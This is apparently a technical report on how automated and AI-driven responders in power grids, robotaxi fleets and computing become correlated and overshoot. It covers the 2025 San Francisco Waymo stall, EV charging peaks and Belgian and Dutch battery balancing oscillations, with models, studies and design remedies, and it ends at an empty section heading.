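# Reducing correlation among AI-driven responders in critical infrastructure: design options and what they cost

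## How responders become correlated and what the correlation costs

Power grids, roads and computing services increasingly rely on responders, automated systems that decide by themselves how to react to an event or a signal. A car charger starts when electricity becomes cheap. A solar inverter, the device that feeds a panel's output into the grid, switches off when the grid frequency leaves its normal range. A program resends a request that has failed. Some responders are AI agents or other learning systems, and others are simple controls that follow a fixed rule.

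A responder's reaction usually makes sense on its own, but when thousands react the same way at the same moment, their combined response can exceed the need and create a new problem, either in the opposite direction or in another place. This is called an overshoot. Responses are correlated to the degree that responders take the same action at the same time more often than their average rate of acting would produce by chance. Designers can reduce this correlation in several ways, but most have drawbacks, such as losing a few minutes of cheap charging or leaving some jobs unfinished.

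On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its driverless taxis were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The software in each car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. In uncertain cases, it asks a remote employee to confirm that the car may proceed, and the car waits for the answer. This precaution is sensible for a single car, and it worked for the whole fleet for the first five hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume, answers slowed, and cars stood still at dark intersections on streets already congested by the outage. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

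Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark signals, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* lists at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve, an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters blocked on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The authority also writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The driving mostly worked, but every car relied on the same remote staff at once, and the staff could not keep up.

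### Five sources of correlation

The cars in San Francisco faced the same blackout and followed the same protocol. Responders can act alike because they receive the same signal, run the same model or rule, trip at the same threshold, follow the same clock, or watch one another. Real cases tend to combine several of these causes.

A shared signal is information that all responders receive in the same form, such as a price, a status report or the grid frequency. For example, batteries in Belgium and the Netherlands react to the same imbalance price. Without such a signal, the electricity use of separate households is largely uncorrelated apart from a common daily rhythm, and individual ups and downs cancel out in the total. *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response* (2022) models households with batteries that charge according to a real-time price. On average,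 the batteries shift demand as intended, but the total load clusters at zero and at its maximum. The peaks do not always fall in the cheapest periods, so demand can be high just when generation is short.

A shared model or rule can also make responders act alike, even when the signals they receive differ somewhat. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) raises the concern that agents from different firms may converge on similar strategies without any agreement if they are built on overlapping training data and similar foundation models (the large general-purpose models from which developers build specific products). That is a prediction, but the Waymo fleet is an actual case, although its cars shared a simple rule instead of a learned strategy. Every car followed a confirmation protocol that the company had written during its early deployment and had not yet adapted to the fleet's later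 size.

Equipment from different makers, even with entirely different internals, will still act together if every unit trips at the same value. Varying the trip values helps, but a large enough change in the signal will cross all of them. *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control* (2017) describes thermostatically controlled devices that bid for power every five minutes, each with its own temperature set-point and bid curve. When the base price dropped from 20 to 9 dollars per megawatt-hour, many devices competed for power at once, and total demand began to oscillate despite their differences.

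Shared clock times correlate responders most where tariffs change at fixed hours. In *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025) ran charging data from 96 British homes through simulated local networks. A cheap tariff typically ran from 23:30 to 05:30, and a scheduling company set each car to charge in that window. Once about 20% of homes had an electric car, a new peak formed around 01:00. Beyond 30%, it consistently exceeded the traditional evening peak, reaching 2.4 to 4 times that peak at its highest, depending on the network. Moving the cars closer to or farther from the transformer made almost no difference, which suggests that timing caused the new peak.

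Finally, responders may see what others do and follow. Economists call this an informational cascade when agents set aside their own evidence because of the choices they have watched others make. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hansen and Lee gave language models a test first run on financial professionals. The models followed their private information 61–97% of the time, against 46–51% for the humans, and cascades appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions, against roughly 20% of the humans'. On this evidence, off-the-shelf language models herd less than traders, but models explicitly instructed to maximise profit did begin to cascade when doing so was profitable, and a firm would probably deploy something closer to those. The human results are also evidence against the claim in *Regulating autonomous and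 agentic AI* that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional, since people in a cascade need not have agreed to act alike.

Responders' actions in one round can become the signal they react to in the next. In a scenario from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), shopping agents all pick the cheapest energy retailer, the retailer raises its price when demand surges, and the agents all switch to the next retailer, which then also raises its price.

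### What correlation does to the total

Suppose that $N$ equal responders face the same event. The contribution of each has variance $\sigma^2$, and the contributions of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the total $S$ is the sum of the $N$ single variances plus a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ for each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2 = N\sigma^2\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

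If $\rho$ is zero, the bracket equals 1 and the standard deviation grows only with the square root of $N$. That is why grid operators could long rely on the law of large numbers: a fleet a hundred times larger is, relative to its size, ten times steadier. The pair term grows with the square of $N$, however, and soon dominates. Dividing $N$ by the bracket gives the effective number of independent responders,

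$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

which is the number of independent units that would make an equally large fleet fluctuate just as much.

If there are 100 units of 10 MW, and each acts with probability 0.5, the expected total is 500 MW whatever the correlation. Each unit contributes either 10 MW or nothing, so its standard deviation $\sigma$ is 5 MW.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the total | Effective number of responders |
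|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 MW | 100 |
| 0.01 | 71 MW | 50 |
| 0.05 | 122 MW | 17 |
| 0.2 | 228 MW | 4.8 |
| 1 | 500 MW | 1 |

A correlation of 0.01, too small to notice by comparing two units, halves the effective number. At 0.2, the hundred units fluctuate like five independent blocks of about 200 MW each. Adding more units then hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$. Even a thousand units with a correlation of 0.2 have an effective number of only 4.98.

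The formula gives the standard deviation of the total but not the probability of an extreme total. Two fleets can both have a correlation of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 228 MW, yet differ greatly in their extremes. In the first fleet, each unit copies a shared coin toss with a probability of about 0.45 and otherwise tosses its own coin, so the total is near either 276 MW or 724 MW. In the second, the units act independently in four events out of five and all do the same thing in the remaining one. The second fleet's total is usually near 500 MW, but in one event out of ten all 1,000 MW act, and in another one out of ten nothing does. A power line that fails above 900 MW would be practically safe with the first fleet but would fail in about one event out of ten with the second. For infrastructure, extreme totals usually matter more than the spread, so a trial that reports only averages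 and standard deviations can miss the main danger.

### A wrong average and too much variation

A combined response can miss the need in two ways, and the cures differ. If the grid needs $D$ megawatts, the expected squared miss splits into two parts:

$$E[(S-D)^2] = (E[S]-D)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(S)$$

Suppose 300 MW is needed from 100 units that total 1,000 MW. If each unit acts with probability 0.5, the average response is 200 MW too large. Making the units independent doesn't change that average; it only makes the overshoot more consistent. Lowering the probability to 0.3 corrects the average. But if all units then follow one common random draw, all 1,000 MW act in 30% of events and none in the rest, so each response is either 700 MW too large or 300 MW too small.

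Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, reviewed 44 studies of electric cars that charge in response to prices and found that almost all report a new local peak in demand. Of the 38 studies that were simulations, 34 held the wholesale price fixed however many cars charged. Hirth then used German data for 2025 to simulate 100 households on one local grid, half of which had a car that responded to the hourly price. With fixed prices, the local peak rose by 260%, even after adjusting for the extra electricity the cars use. When heavy charging in an hour could raise that hour's price, as it would in a national market, the increase was only 5%. This price feedback reduced charging in the cheapest hours, even though all the cars still received the same price and none behaved at random.

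The result depends on two conditions that may not hold everywhere. The first is that electricity retailers correctly anticipate how their customers' cars will react, and Hirth notes that, anecdotally, today's retailers do not. The second is that electric car ownership is near the national average. In an affluent district with far more electric cars, their combined demand barely affects the national price, and the peak returns.

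Waymo also tried to lower the average number of confirmation requests from its cars. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. It also has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests. Spreading the same requests over time would have helped less, because each car would have waited at its intersection while its request was delayed.

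Whether a case counts as a wrong average or as correlation can depend on the period considered. Samende and colleagues found a peak at 01:00 that recurs on an average night. In that hour alone, the average is wrong because too many cars have too high a probability of charging. Over the whole night, the cars start and pause together, so their charging is correlated. Random start times help in either case because they lower each car's probability of charging in any given minute of the rush.

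Low correlation is not valuable in itself either. If the need is 1,000 MW, all 100 units should act, and a unit that acts at random is faulty. During the San Francisco blackout, officials urged residents to stay off the streets, and Waymo rightly directed its whole fleet to pull over and park. The company then brought the cars back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. Within one evening, the same fleet needed a uniform response and then a staggered one. Under the definition of correlation, $\sigma$ is zero when every unit is certain to act, because the average rate explains all of their agreement.

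### Yardsticks and design options

Judging a remedy requires knowing how bad the outcome would be without it and how good it could get. In the earlier example of 100 units and a need of 300 MW, the response overshoots by 700 MW if every unit acts and falls short by 300 MW if none does. The best possible outcome, called the coordinated maximum, is the one in which someone could assign each unit its action, so that exactly 30 would act and meet the need. Reaching it requires a central controller, current knowledge of every unit and communication links that survive the emergency.

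The independent-choice benchmark lies between these. It is the best expected result when every responder chooses independently at random, with the same probability of acting. Here the best probability is close to 0.3, and the average miss is about 36 MW. Responders can reach the benchmark without communicating, but somebody has to know the right probability, and the responders have to follow it. A remedy that beats the benchmark must have given responders some information about who should act.

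Language models do not seem to adopt this policy on their own. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) studied 154 agents playing a capacity game across 43 experiments. None of the types of behaviour it identified came close to a calibrated random choice, even after 100 rounds of feedback.

The fourth yardstick is the efficiency cost, which is the performance a design gives up to lower correlation, measured in units that suit the case, such as jobs, minutes, money or energy. *Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems* (2018) describes a field test in which operators throttled a group of heat pumps and then released them. Releasing all the pumps at once at noon produced a rebound of 64.8 kW as they restored their normal temperatures. Staggering the releases kept the rebound below 32.6 kW. The efficiency cost presumably falls on the homes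 whose pumps stay throttled longest, and would be measured in minutes or degrees.

The main design options, each of which aims at one or more of the five sources, are these:

- Staggered information gives responders different information, or the same information at different times, so that they do not all see one attractive choice at once.
- Random timing leaves the decision alone and adds a random delay before each responder carries it out.
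- A private random number is a random value given to one responder only, on which it can base its choice, as in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), an experiment with AI agents and a recovered server.
- Heterogeneity means mixing models, training, rules or settings, so that the same event leads to different reactions.
- A local threshold is a trigger value stored in the responder itself, which the responder compares with something it measures on the spot.

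The last two have known complications. The thermostatic devices with differing set-points synchronised anyway. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, prompts that told agents to go against the majority mostly produced opportunistic agents, the type that contributed most to overload, so telling some agents to be different does not guarantee a useful difference. *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?* (2017) simulates price-driven washing machines that check the voltage at their own connection before they follow a low price. This local measurement gives each machine information about the physical grid that the common price does not contain.

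### Where AI systems already act as responders

The evidence on present deployment is uneven, and it is clearest for roads. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the magazine Fast Company, puts Waymo's fleet at more than 4,000 vehicles in 15 American cities, with about 500,000 paid trips a week. These cars operate on public streets without a driver, and the blackout is a documented case in which they acted alike with harmful results.

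In electricity, automated responders are common, though most of them need no learned model. Hirth names commercial services that schedule the charging of customers' cars according to the wholesale price: Intelligent Octopus Go and Charge Anytime in Britain, and Jedlix in the Netherlands and France. NESO, the British grid operator, found that smart tariffs already shift household demand. It has also run a trial in which home chargers took part for the first time in its balancing mechanism, the market it uses to correct mismatches between supply and demand at short notice. In a separate project, NESO listed "common-mode behaviour reducing load diversity" among the risks of car charging, with tariffs, accidents and malicious intent as possible triggers. These examples are good evidence for synchronised automation but little evidence about AI in the narrower sense, since a scheduler that looks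 up the cheapest hours can cause the whole effect.

The fullest account of how AI agents in energy trading could become correlated is a hypothetical scenario that Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*. A favourable weather forecast pushes a sentiment score past a preset threshold, trading bots buy, other agents and human traders follow the rising price, and news coverage of the rise draws in more buyers. They cite published work on each capability the chain requires, such as automatic order placement and bidding strategies that learn from past results, but they do not document a case of the whole chain in a power market. The empirical study they cite for herding covers market participants in oil-price swings and in crises such as the global financial crisis and COVID-19. The wider scenario also assumes AI agents at the level of the national grid,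 where, they write, human operators in control centres form the backbone today.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, go further and state that frontier AI, meaning large general-purpose models and the agents built on them, is increasingly used in operations that support energy, water, transport and other critical services. They name shared models and synchronised automation as ways one failure can spread. Their worked example from the grid is again a scenario, in which an AI assistant recommends a switching action to a human operator. The assistant is not itself a responder, because the operator still decides. But if many control rooms bought the same assistant and tired operators accepted most of its advice, the operators' decisions could become correlated.

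## Belgium and the Netherlands: batteries that react to the same imbalance price

Every minute, the grid operators in Belgium and the Netherlands publish the gap between electricity supply and demand and the cost of correcting it. They share this signal deliberately and pay companies that help close the gap. Batteries can react within seconds, and a moderate number of them makes balancing cheaper. In the Netherlands, however, so many have reacted at once that they helped to swing the grid back and forth between shortage and surplus.

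### How deviating from schedule earns money

Supply and demand on an electricity grid have to match at every moment. The frequency rises above its normal 50 Hz when production exceeds consumption and falls below it when production is too low. The grid operator corrects the difference with reserves. *Wijziging publicatietijdstip biedprijsladders balanceringsenergie* (2026), a draft decision by the Dutch market regulator ACM, describes the procedure. For each quarter-hour, power plants, batteries and other providers offer to raise or lower their output or consumption at a stated price. The operator ranks these offers from cheapest to most expensive in a bid ladder and activates as many as it needs. Automatic reserves follow a control signal, which the Belgian operator recalculates every four seconds. Manual reserves come in larger blocks and respond more slowly.

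Every grid connection belongs to the portfolio of a balance responsible party, a company that is financially responsible for differences between planned and actual flows, such as a retailer, a wind-farm operator or a firm that controls thousands of home batteries. After each quarter-hour, the grid operator compares the company's schedule with its meter readings and charges or credits the difference at the imbalance price. This price depends mainly on the cost of the reserves that the grid operator activated (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026, *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*). Normally, the same price applies in both directions, so during a shortage a company that took out more electricity than planned pays it, and a company that fed in more than planned receives it.

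That symmetry makes it profitable to deviate from a schedule in the direction that reduces the grid's imbalance. Suppose a power plant fails, leaving the grid short, and the imbalance price rises to 300 euros per megawatt-hour. A battery owner with nothing scheduled discharges 10 MW for twelve minutes, and the grid operator pays 600 euros for the 2 MWh. But if so many batteries do the same that the quarter-hour ends in surplus, the price may be minus 50 euros, and the owner has to pay 100 euros.

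Engineers call this passive, implicit or smart balancing. The battery's owner has made no commitment and can stop at any time, whereas a provider of reserves must follow the operator's instructions. According to Tolstrup and colleagues, companies react this way even where the rules forbid it, because any imbalance price creates the incentive. Belgium and the Netherlands also publish data that companies can react to. Belgium publishes a provisional price every minute, with a two-minute delay. The *balance delta* page of TenneT, the Dutch operator, shows the last half-hour in one-minute snapshots, a few minutes late. But what owners earn or owe depends on TenneT's results for every four seconds, so their batteries respond to data that is older and coarser than the data used for settlement.

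Only some of the responders in this case learn. The batteries in the main Belgian simulation follow fixed price thresholds. A German game-theory study models companies that adjust their behavior based on past payoffs, and the Belgian operator has trained bots by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out actions and increasingly repeats those that earned the most. Outsiders do not know how companies on the Dutch market control their batteries, so the Dutch record is evidence about fast automation that may or may not have involved AI.

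### A toy model of late reactions

A toy model, which serves only as an illustration, shows why a delay of a few minutes matters. Let $x(t)$ be the shortage in step $t$, with negative values for a surplus, and let the batteries add $g$ megawatts of output for every megawatt of shortage. If they all react at once, then

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - g\,x(t) = (1-g)\,x(t)$$

With $g=1$, the shortage disappears in one step. With a larger $g$, the batteries overshoot, but each swing is smaller than the last as long as $g$ stays below 2.

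Now let every battery react to a figure that is one step old:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - g\,x(t-1)$$

Substituting $x(t)=\lambda^t$ gives $\lambda^2-\lambda+g=0$. For $g$ above ¼, the two roots are complex numbers of size $\sqrt{g}$, so the swings grow once $g$ exceeds 1, which is half the limit without the delay.

If half the batteries react at once and half react one step late, the equation becomes

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - \tfrac{g}{2}\,x(t) - \tfrac{g}{2}\,x(t-1)$$

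The product of the roots is now $g/2$, and the limit is 2 again. The table shows how an initial shortage of 100 MW develops when $g=1.5$.

| Step | All react at once | All react one step late | Half at once, half late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −50 | 100 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | −50 | −69 |
| 3 | −13 | −200 | −36 |
| 4 | 6 | −125 | 43 |
| 5 | −3 | 175 | 38 |
| 6 | 2 | 363 | −23 |

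A uniform delay leaves the batteries' reactions as correlated as before and makes all of them out of date, whereas staggering makes them less correlated. In step 2 of the last column, the late half is still discharging in response to the original 100 MW, and the grid overshoots. In steps 3 and 5, however, the two halves push in opposite directions, and their responses partly cancel. With a quarter of the batteries late instead of half, the limit rises to 4. The exact limits are specific to this simple model, but the difference between delaying and staggering comes up again in later sections, for example with old load reports in computing.

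Real batteries often react all or nothing, which makes $g$ depend on the size of the imbalance. If 300 MW of batteries switch to full power in response to a 300 MW shortage, $g$ is 1 and they cover the shortage exactly. If the shortage is only 50 MW, $g$ is 6. The same fleet can therefore help with large imbalances but overcorrect small ones.

### The Belgian simulation

*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a fleet on Belgian data for 2023. In every simulated minute, the program adds the batteries' output to the historical imbalance, covers the remainder with the cheapest reserve bids that providers actually submitted, and calculates the imbalance price. The batteries receive this price two minutes later. Within limits on stored energy and charging cycles, each battery discharges at full power when the price is above an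 upper threshold, charges at full power when it is below a lower one, and otherwise does nothing.

The simulated batteries differed in their owners' attitude to risk. A fifth of the capacity belonged to owners who ignore risk, three fifths to owners who accept moderate risk, and a fifth to cautious owners. Each group's thresholds were tuned to 2022 prices. This mild heterogeneity did not prevent overshoot. Balancing costs were lowest at 200 MW of responsive capacity, about 12.5% below the level without the batteries. They rose as capacity increased further, and from 450 MW upwards they were higher than without the batteries. The whole increase in activation costs came from reserves that the operator activated to counter overshoots.

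Up to 200 MW, the batteries also reduced the number of minutes with an extreme imbalance. Above 200 MW, adding capacity markedly changed the minute-by-minute imbalances but hardly changed the quarter-hour averages, because the imbalance swung back and forth within the quarter-hour and the swings cancelled out. Grid stability depends on the imbalance from minute to minute (and second to second), but the settlement uses the quarter-hour average, so the payments to battery owners scarcely reflect the swings they cause.

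This helps explain why owners still made money past 450 MW. Profit per megawatt fell steeply until about 200 MW and slowly after that, but it stayed positive, at least before grid fees. Each owner compares its own revenue with its own costs, but the operator pays for the reserves needed against overshoot and recovers only part of that cost from the batteries through the settlement. Falling profits will therefore not reliably stop such a fleet from growing past the point where it ceases to help.

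More encouragingly, from 100 MW upwards, the cautious owners earned more than those with a medium appetite for risk. Bruninx and colleagues suggest that higher thresholds kept the cautious owners' batteries from responding when overshoot was likely. Other owners who noticed this might raise their own thresholds, but thresholds were fixed in the simulation, so the study does not show how far owners would adapt.

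The pattern of early savings followed by overshoot is easier to trust than the figure of 450, because the two capacity figures are specific to the simulation. Both count capacity added to any passive balancing that already shaped the Belgian imbalance in 2023. The simulation also uses one-minute steps instead of four-second ones, leaves out the exchange of reserves with neighbouring countries, and activates manual reserves only after an imbalance appears, while the Belgian operator usually orders them in advance.

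### Two companies and one shortage

A fixed threshold rule ignores what others do. In *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing*, Lips and Lens (2025) asked whether companies that do consider each other would avoid the problem. In their game, a power plant fails and leaves a shortage of 200 MW. Two companies can each respond with 150 MW. If only one responds, a shortage of 50 MW remains and that company gains $g$ (a sum of money here, unlike in the toy model). If both respond, they create a surplus of 100 MW and each loses $l$. A company that stays out earns nothing.

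The game has two equilibria in which one company always responds and the other never does, and that would be ideal for the grid. But nothing in a symmetric game determines which company gets the profitable role. There is also an equilibrium in which each company responds at random with probability $p$. Neither can then improve its result by acting more or less often, which requires an expected payoff of zero from responding:

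$$(1-p)\,g - p\,l = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{g}{g+l}$$

Both companies respond, and overreact, with probability $p^2$. Lips and Lens took the gains and losses from a dynamic model of the German grid. They varied the time of the response, the ramp rate (how fast a battery may change its output) and the pricing rule, and let the companies learn from repeated play using a formula that fits real players' behaviour fairly well. The first two result columns show rounded values of $p^2$, and the last two show the average over many learning simulations.

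| Response starts | Ramp rate, per minute | Equilibrium, German pricing | Equilibrium, Dutch pricing | Learned, German pricing | Learned, Dutch pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minute 1 | 400% | 14% | 13% | 15.6% | 14.3% |
| minute 1 | 20% | 22% | 19% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| minute 5 | 400% | 38% | 25% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| minute 5 | 20% | 45% | 28% | 23.9% | 17.6% |
| minute 10 | 400% | 49% | 35% | 24.9% | 19.2% |
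| minute 10 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 25.5% | 23.1% |

Late responses make overreaction more likely, presumably because ten minutes of shortage have largely determined the quarter-hour's price by then. A company that responds late risks little even if the other does too. Slow ramps have a similar but smaller effect. Dutch pricing does somewhat better than German pricing in almost every row because it increases both the possible gain and the possible loss, and increases the loss proportionally more.

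The figures for learned behavior assume that companies keep some randomness in their choices. When they instead always picked the option with the best record, one company nearly always ended up responding while the other abstained, and overreactions fell to 0.5% or less. That result depends on the same two companies interacting repeatedly. Companies would have less opportunity to settle into these roles in a market with many battery operators and changing membership, although Lips and Lens expect most of their findings to hold with more players.

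The probability of an overreaction is only one way to judge the outcome. Another is the average miss. The miss is 200 MW if neither company responds, 50 MW if one does and 100 MW if both do. If the companies choose independently, the average miss is lowest, at 87.5 MW, when each responds with probability 0.75. Coordination could reduce it to 50 MW by having exactly one company respond. At the equilibrium for early, fast responses under German pricing, $p$ is 0.38 and the average miss is about 115 MW. For late, slow responses, $p$ is 0.71 and the average miss is only 88 MW, so the equilibrium with more overreactions is better by this measure. Fewer overreactions can simply mean that companies help less often. However, the calculation ignores that a late response leaves the shortage in place for ten minutes, and that a surplus straight after a shortage forces the reserves to reverse.

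*Agent-Based Analysis of the Impact of Near Real-Time Data and Smart Balancing* (2025) simulated many agents responding to different kinds of published information, using historical imbalances from Germany. Passive balancing considerably reduced the amount and cost of activated reserves, but the grid frequency generally varied more. With some types of data and some agent settings, the safety margins for frequency also shrank. The harm was greatest when the operator published data in coarse steps and with long delays, which agrees with both the toy model and the two-player game.

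### Oscillations and double pricing in the Netherlands

In November 2024, TenneT reported persistent oscillations in its use of reserves. According to Lips and Lens, the oscillations had amplitudes of up to 1 GW, and TenneT attributed them to the very large and fast response to its near-real-time data. Continental Europe shares one grid frequency, and TenneT warned that the oscillations "pose a risk to the system stability of the entire continent".

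Home batteries were among the responders. *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators* (van Rooij, 2025) studies Zonneplan, a Dutch company that operates its customers' batteries together and trades on the imbalance price. The thesis attributes the oscillations to the sudden, widespread and simultaneous use of this strategy. Each home battery is small, but thousands controlled by one operator with one strategy act as a single large responder, because the correlation between them is close to 1.

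In the Netherlands, a quarter-hour falls under "regulation state 2" if TenneT has to regulate both upwards and downwards, with no steady trend in one direction. Two imbalance prices then replace the single price. A company that fed in too much receives only the price for downward regulation, which is low or negative, and a company that took out too much pays the high price for upward regulation. Suppose the two prices are 20 and 200 euros per megawatt-hour. A battery owner who discharged an extra 2 MWh would receive 400 euros in a quarter-hour with only a shortage, but receives 40 euros in regulation state 2. After paying for the stored electricity, the owner has probably made a loss.

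Double pricing thus weakens the incentive whenever the combined response has overshot. But it applies only afterwards, and an owner has to decide without knowing how the quarter-hour will end. The rule also penalises a battery that discharged during the shortage and stopped in time. And because it still uses each company's total for the quarter-hour, a company that discharged and then charged by the same amount pays nothing for the swing it helped cause.

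The deterrent worked slowly for Zonneplan. Van Rooij reconstructed the results of the company's strategy from January 2024 to March 2025 and found that revenue grew at first, then declined from August 2024. The decline came mainly from rising charging costs and, to a lesser extent, from the growing number of quarter-hours in regulation state 2. Zonneplan could reduce its price risk with trades made after the quarter-hour and with other positions in its portfolio. This protection makes sense for the company but weakens the penalty meant to discourage batteries from overshooting together.

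TenneT also bought more reserves, redesigned the controller for its automatic reserves, limited the ramp rate of assets to 20% of their capacity per minute, and temporarily increased the delay in its data from two minutes to five. TenneT meant the longer delay to make the outcome of a response less certain. Lips and Lens consider it counterproductive, because companies would respond later in the quarter-hour, when overreactions are more likely.

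Both views can be right about part of the effect. In the toy model, reacting one step late halves the limit on $g$, so the grid becomes safer only if the uncertainty drives away more than half of the response, and it becomes less safe if most companies keep reacting to older data. None of these studies measured how many owners withdraw. Even if enough do to make the grid safer, the operator loses some help that it could have used.

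The ramp limit is easier to defend. A battery that may change its output by 20% per minute needs five minutes to reach full power. If it starts in minute 1, it loses two and a half minutes' worth of full output, or about 18% of the energy that an instant response would deliver by the end of the quarter-hour. If it starts in minute 10, it loses half. But the slower ramp gives reserves time to adjust, and new data can arrive before the whole fleet is at full power. Lips and Lens found that the limit makes overreactions slightly more likely, but they judge that it improves stability overall because the swings are slower.

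It is uncertain whether the package worked. The *ALFC report 2025* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, counts 13,922 minutes outside the normal frequency range for the continent as a whole. This is within the target of at most 15,000 and clearly better than in the two years before, but many things affect the number, and it does not isolate the Dutch contribution.

Local networks are at risk as well as the national balance. CE Delft's *LS-netcongestie door kortetermijnmarktprikkels* (2025), a Dutch study, warns that many devices responding to the imbalance price could cause sudden and unpredictable peaks in a neighbourhood. A response that helps the national balance can still overload a street's cable, and neither double pricing nor a more accurate national price would prevent that.

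### Changing the price formula

Belgium has concentrated on the design of the price. *“Real-time price” design note II* (2025), from the Belgian grid operator Elia, examines how sudden jumps in Elia's price formula can set off oscillations. When the imbalance is between −25 and +25 MW, the price stays near a reference value, so nobody has reason to react. Just outside this range, it can jump to the price of the most expensive reserve in use. A change from 24 to 26 MW may push the price past the thresholds at which many batteries respond. Their response moves the imbalance back inside the range, so the price drops and the batteries stop.

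Elia shortlisted two replacements. One keeps the quiet range but smooths its edges, by giving the reference price a weight that fades as the imbalance grows. In the version that Bruninx and colleagues simulated, this weight is

$$w = e^{-(SI/25)^4}$$

where $SI$ is the imbalance in megawatts. The weight is 97% at 10 MW, 37% at 25 MW and practically zero at 40 MW. The jump is gone, but the price still changes character within about 30 MW, which is small compared with a fleet of several hundred megawatts. The other candidate averages the prices of automatic and manual reserves, weighted by the volume of each. A small activation of a very expensive bid then no longer sets the price for everyone.

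To compare the two formulas, Elia trained bots to earn money in a simulated market. Each bot controlled something like a fast battery, received imbalance data with a two-minute delay, and could not communicate with the others. At the end of each quarter-hour, it received a reward or penalty according to the formula under test. The bots first acted at random and recorded the results, then chose the actions with the highest expected earnings. Elia counted the oscillations within the quarter-hour and checked whether the total imbalance fell. Unlike Belgian companies, the bots never received a running price, and Elia asked market participants whether the exercise was useful or too abstract.

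Elia rates the smoothed formula poorly on oscillations because even a smoothed edge can cause them. The weights in the weighted average are known only afterwards, which makes it hard to publish a reliable price during the quarter-hour. The weighted average might also reward companies for making an imbalance worse unless Elia adds safeguards. Elia chose neither and announced that it would propose a formula in 2026.

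The simulation by Bruninx and colleagues suggests that the best price formula depends on how much capacity reacts. At low capacities, the current and smoothed formulas gave lower costs because their stronger prices attracted more help. From 300 MW upwards, the weighted average was cheapest because its milder prices caused fewer overshoots. The differences were slight, though, and costs followed the same curve under all three formulas, so a better formula shifts the point of overshoot somewhat but does not remove it.

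Part of the problem lies outside the formula. Elia describes a quarter-hour in which the imbalance swings evenly around zero. The average is zero and no response is needed, but a running price based on the minutes so far gives a strong signal at first and a weaker one later. Elia therefore wants to publish a forecast of the final price, and tried this from September to November 2024. A good forecast would remove these false signals, but everyone would still react to the same forecast and could overshoot together unless it accounts for the response it provokes.

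### Controllers that anticipate the market

Bruninx and colleagues see more promise in battery controllers that account for the battery's own effect on the price. Researchers have built such controllers, some with reinforcement learning and others with model predictive control, which simulates several steps ahead and picks the best plan. Most of this work models a single company maximising its profit, usually in quarter-hour steps. It does not show that a market with many such controllers would be stable.

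A small calculation, again only an illustration, shows what could go wrong. Let the price be proportional to the shortage that remains after all responses. An owner who sees a shortage $X$ and assumes that nobody else will react earns most by supplying $q=X/2$, since a larger response would depress the price too much. If ten owners reason in this way, they supply $5X$ together and create a surplus four times as large as the original shortage. If each of $N$ owners also correctly anticipates the others, the best response is

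$$q = \frac{X}{N+1}$$

and the total is $NX/(N+1)$. Ten owners then cover 91% of the shortage and never overshoot. So it is not enough for a controller to know its own effect on the market. It also needs an estimate of how many others will react, and that number changes from day to day and is private.

In this example, the owners leave part of the shortage uncovered to keep the price up. This efficiency loss is 9% of the shortage with ten owners and 50% with one. A fleet of anticipating controllers could therefore be very stable and still leave much useful capacity idle if a few companies own most of the batteries. Bruninx and colleagues also mention cruder instruments, such as prescribing the shape of every response or penalizing assets that contribute to large overshoots. Both would need rules about individual batteries, which passive balancing has so far operated without.

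A more direct remedy is to move fast batteries out of passive balancing and into the reserve market, where the operator decides how much each battery delivers. This comes closest to the coordinated maximum. Elia wants large batteries to earn more there than by reacting to the imbalance price. For home batteries, van Rooij simulated three bidding strategies. The best one based its bids on the previous day's auction price and earned more than Zonneplan's passive strategy throughout the period. It could also earn money in regulation state 2, where passive balancing fails. Van Rooij compared simulated bids with a reconstruction of a real strategy, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

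Not every asset can make this move. A factory may cut its consumption for twenty minutes when the price is very high, but only if its orders allow it, so the cut is hard to promise in a bid. Elia wants to keep passive balancing open for such cases. That would also lower the correlation, because factories with different orders and constraints are less likely to react in the same minute than batteries with similar software.

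### Publishing faster, later or not to everyone at once

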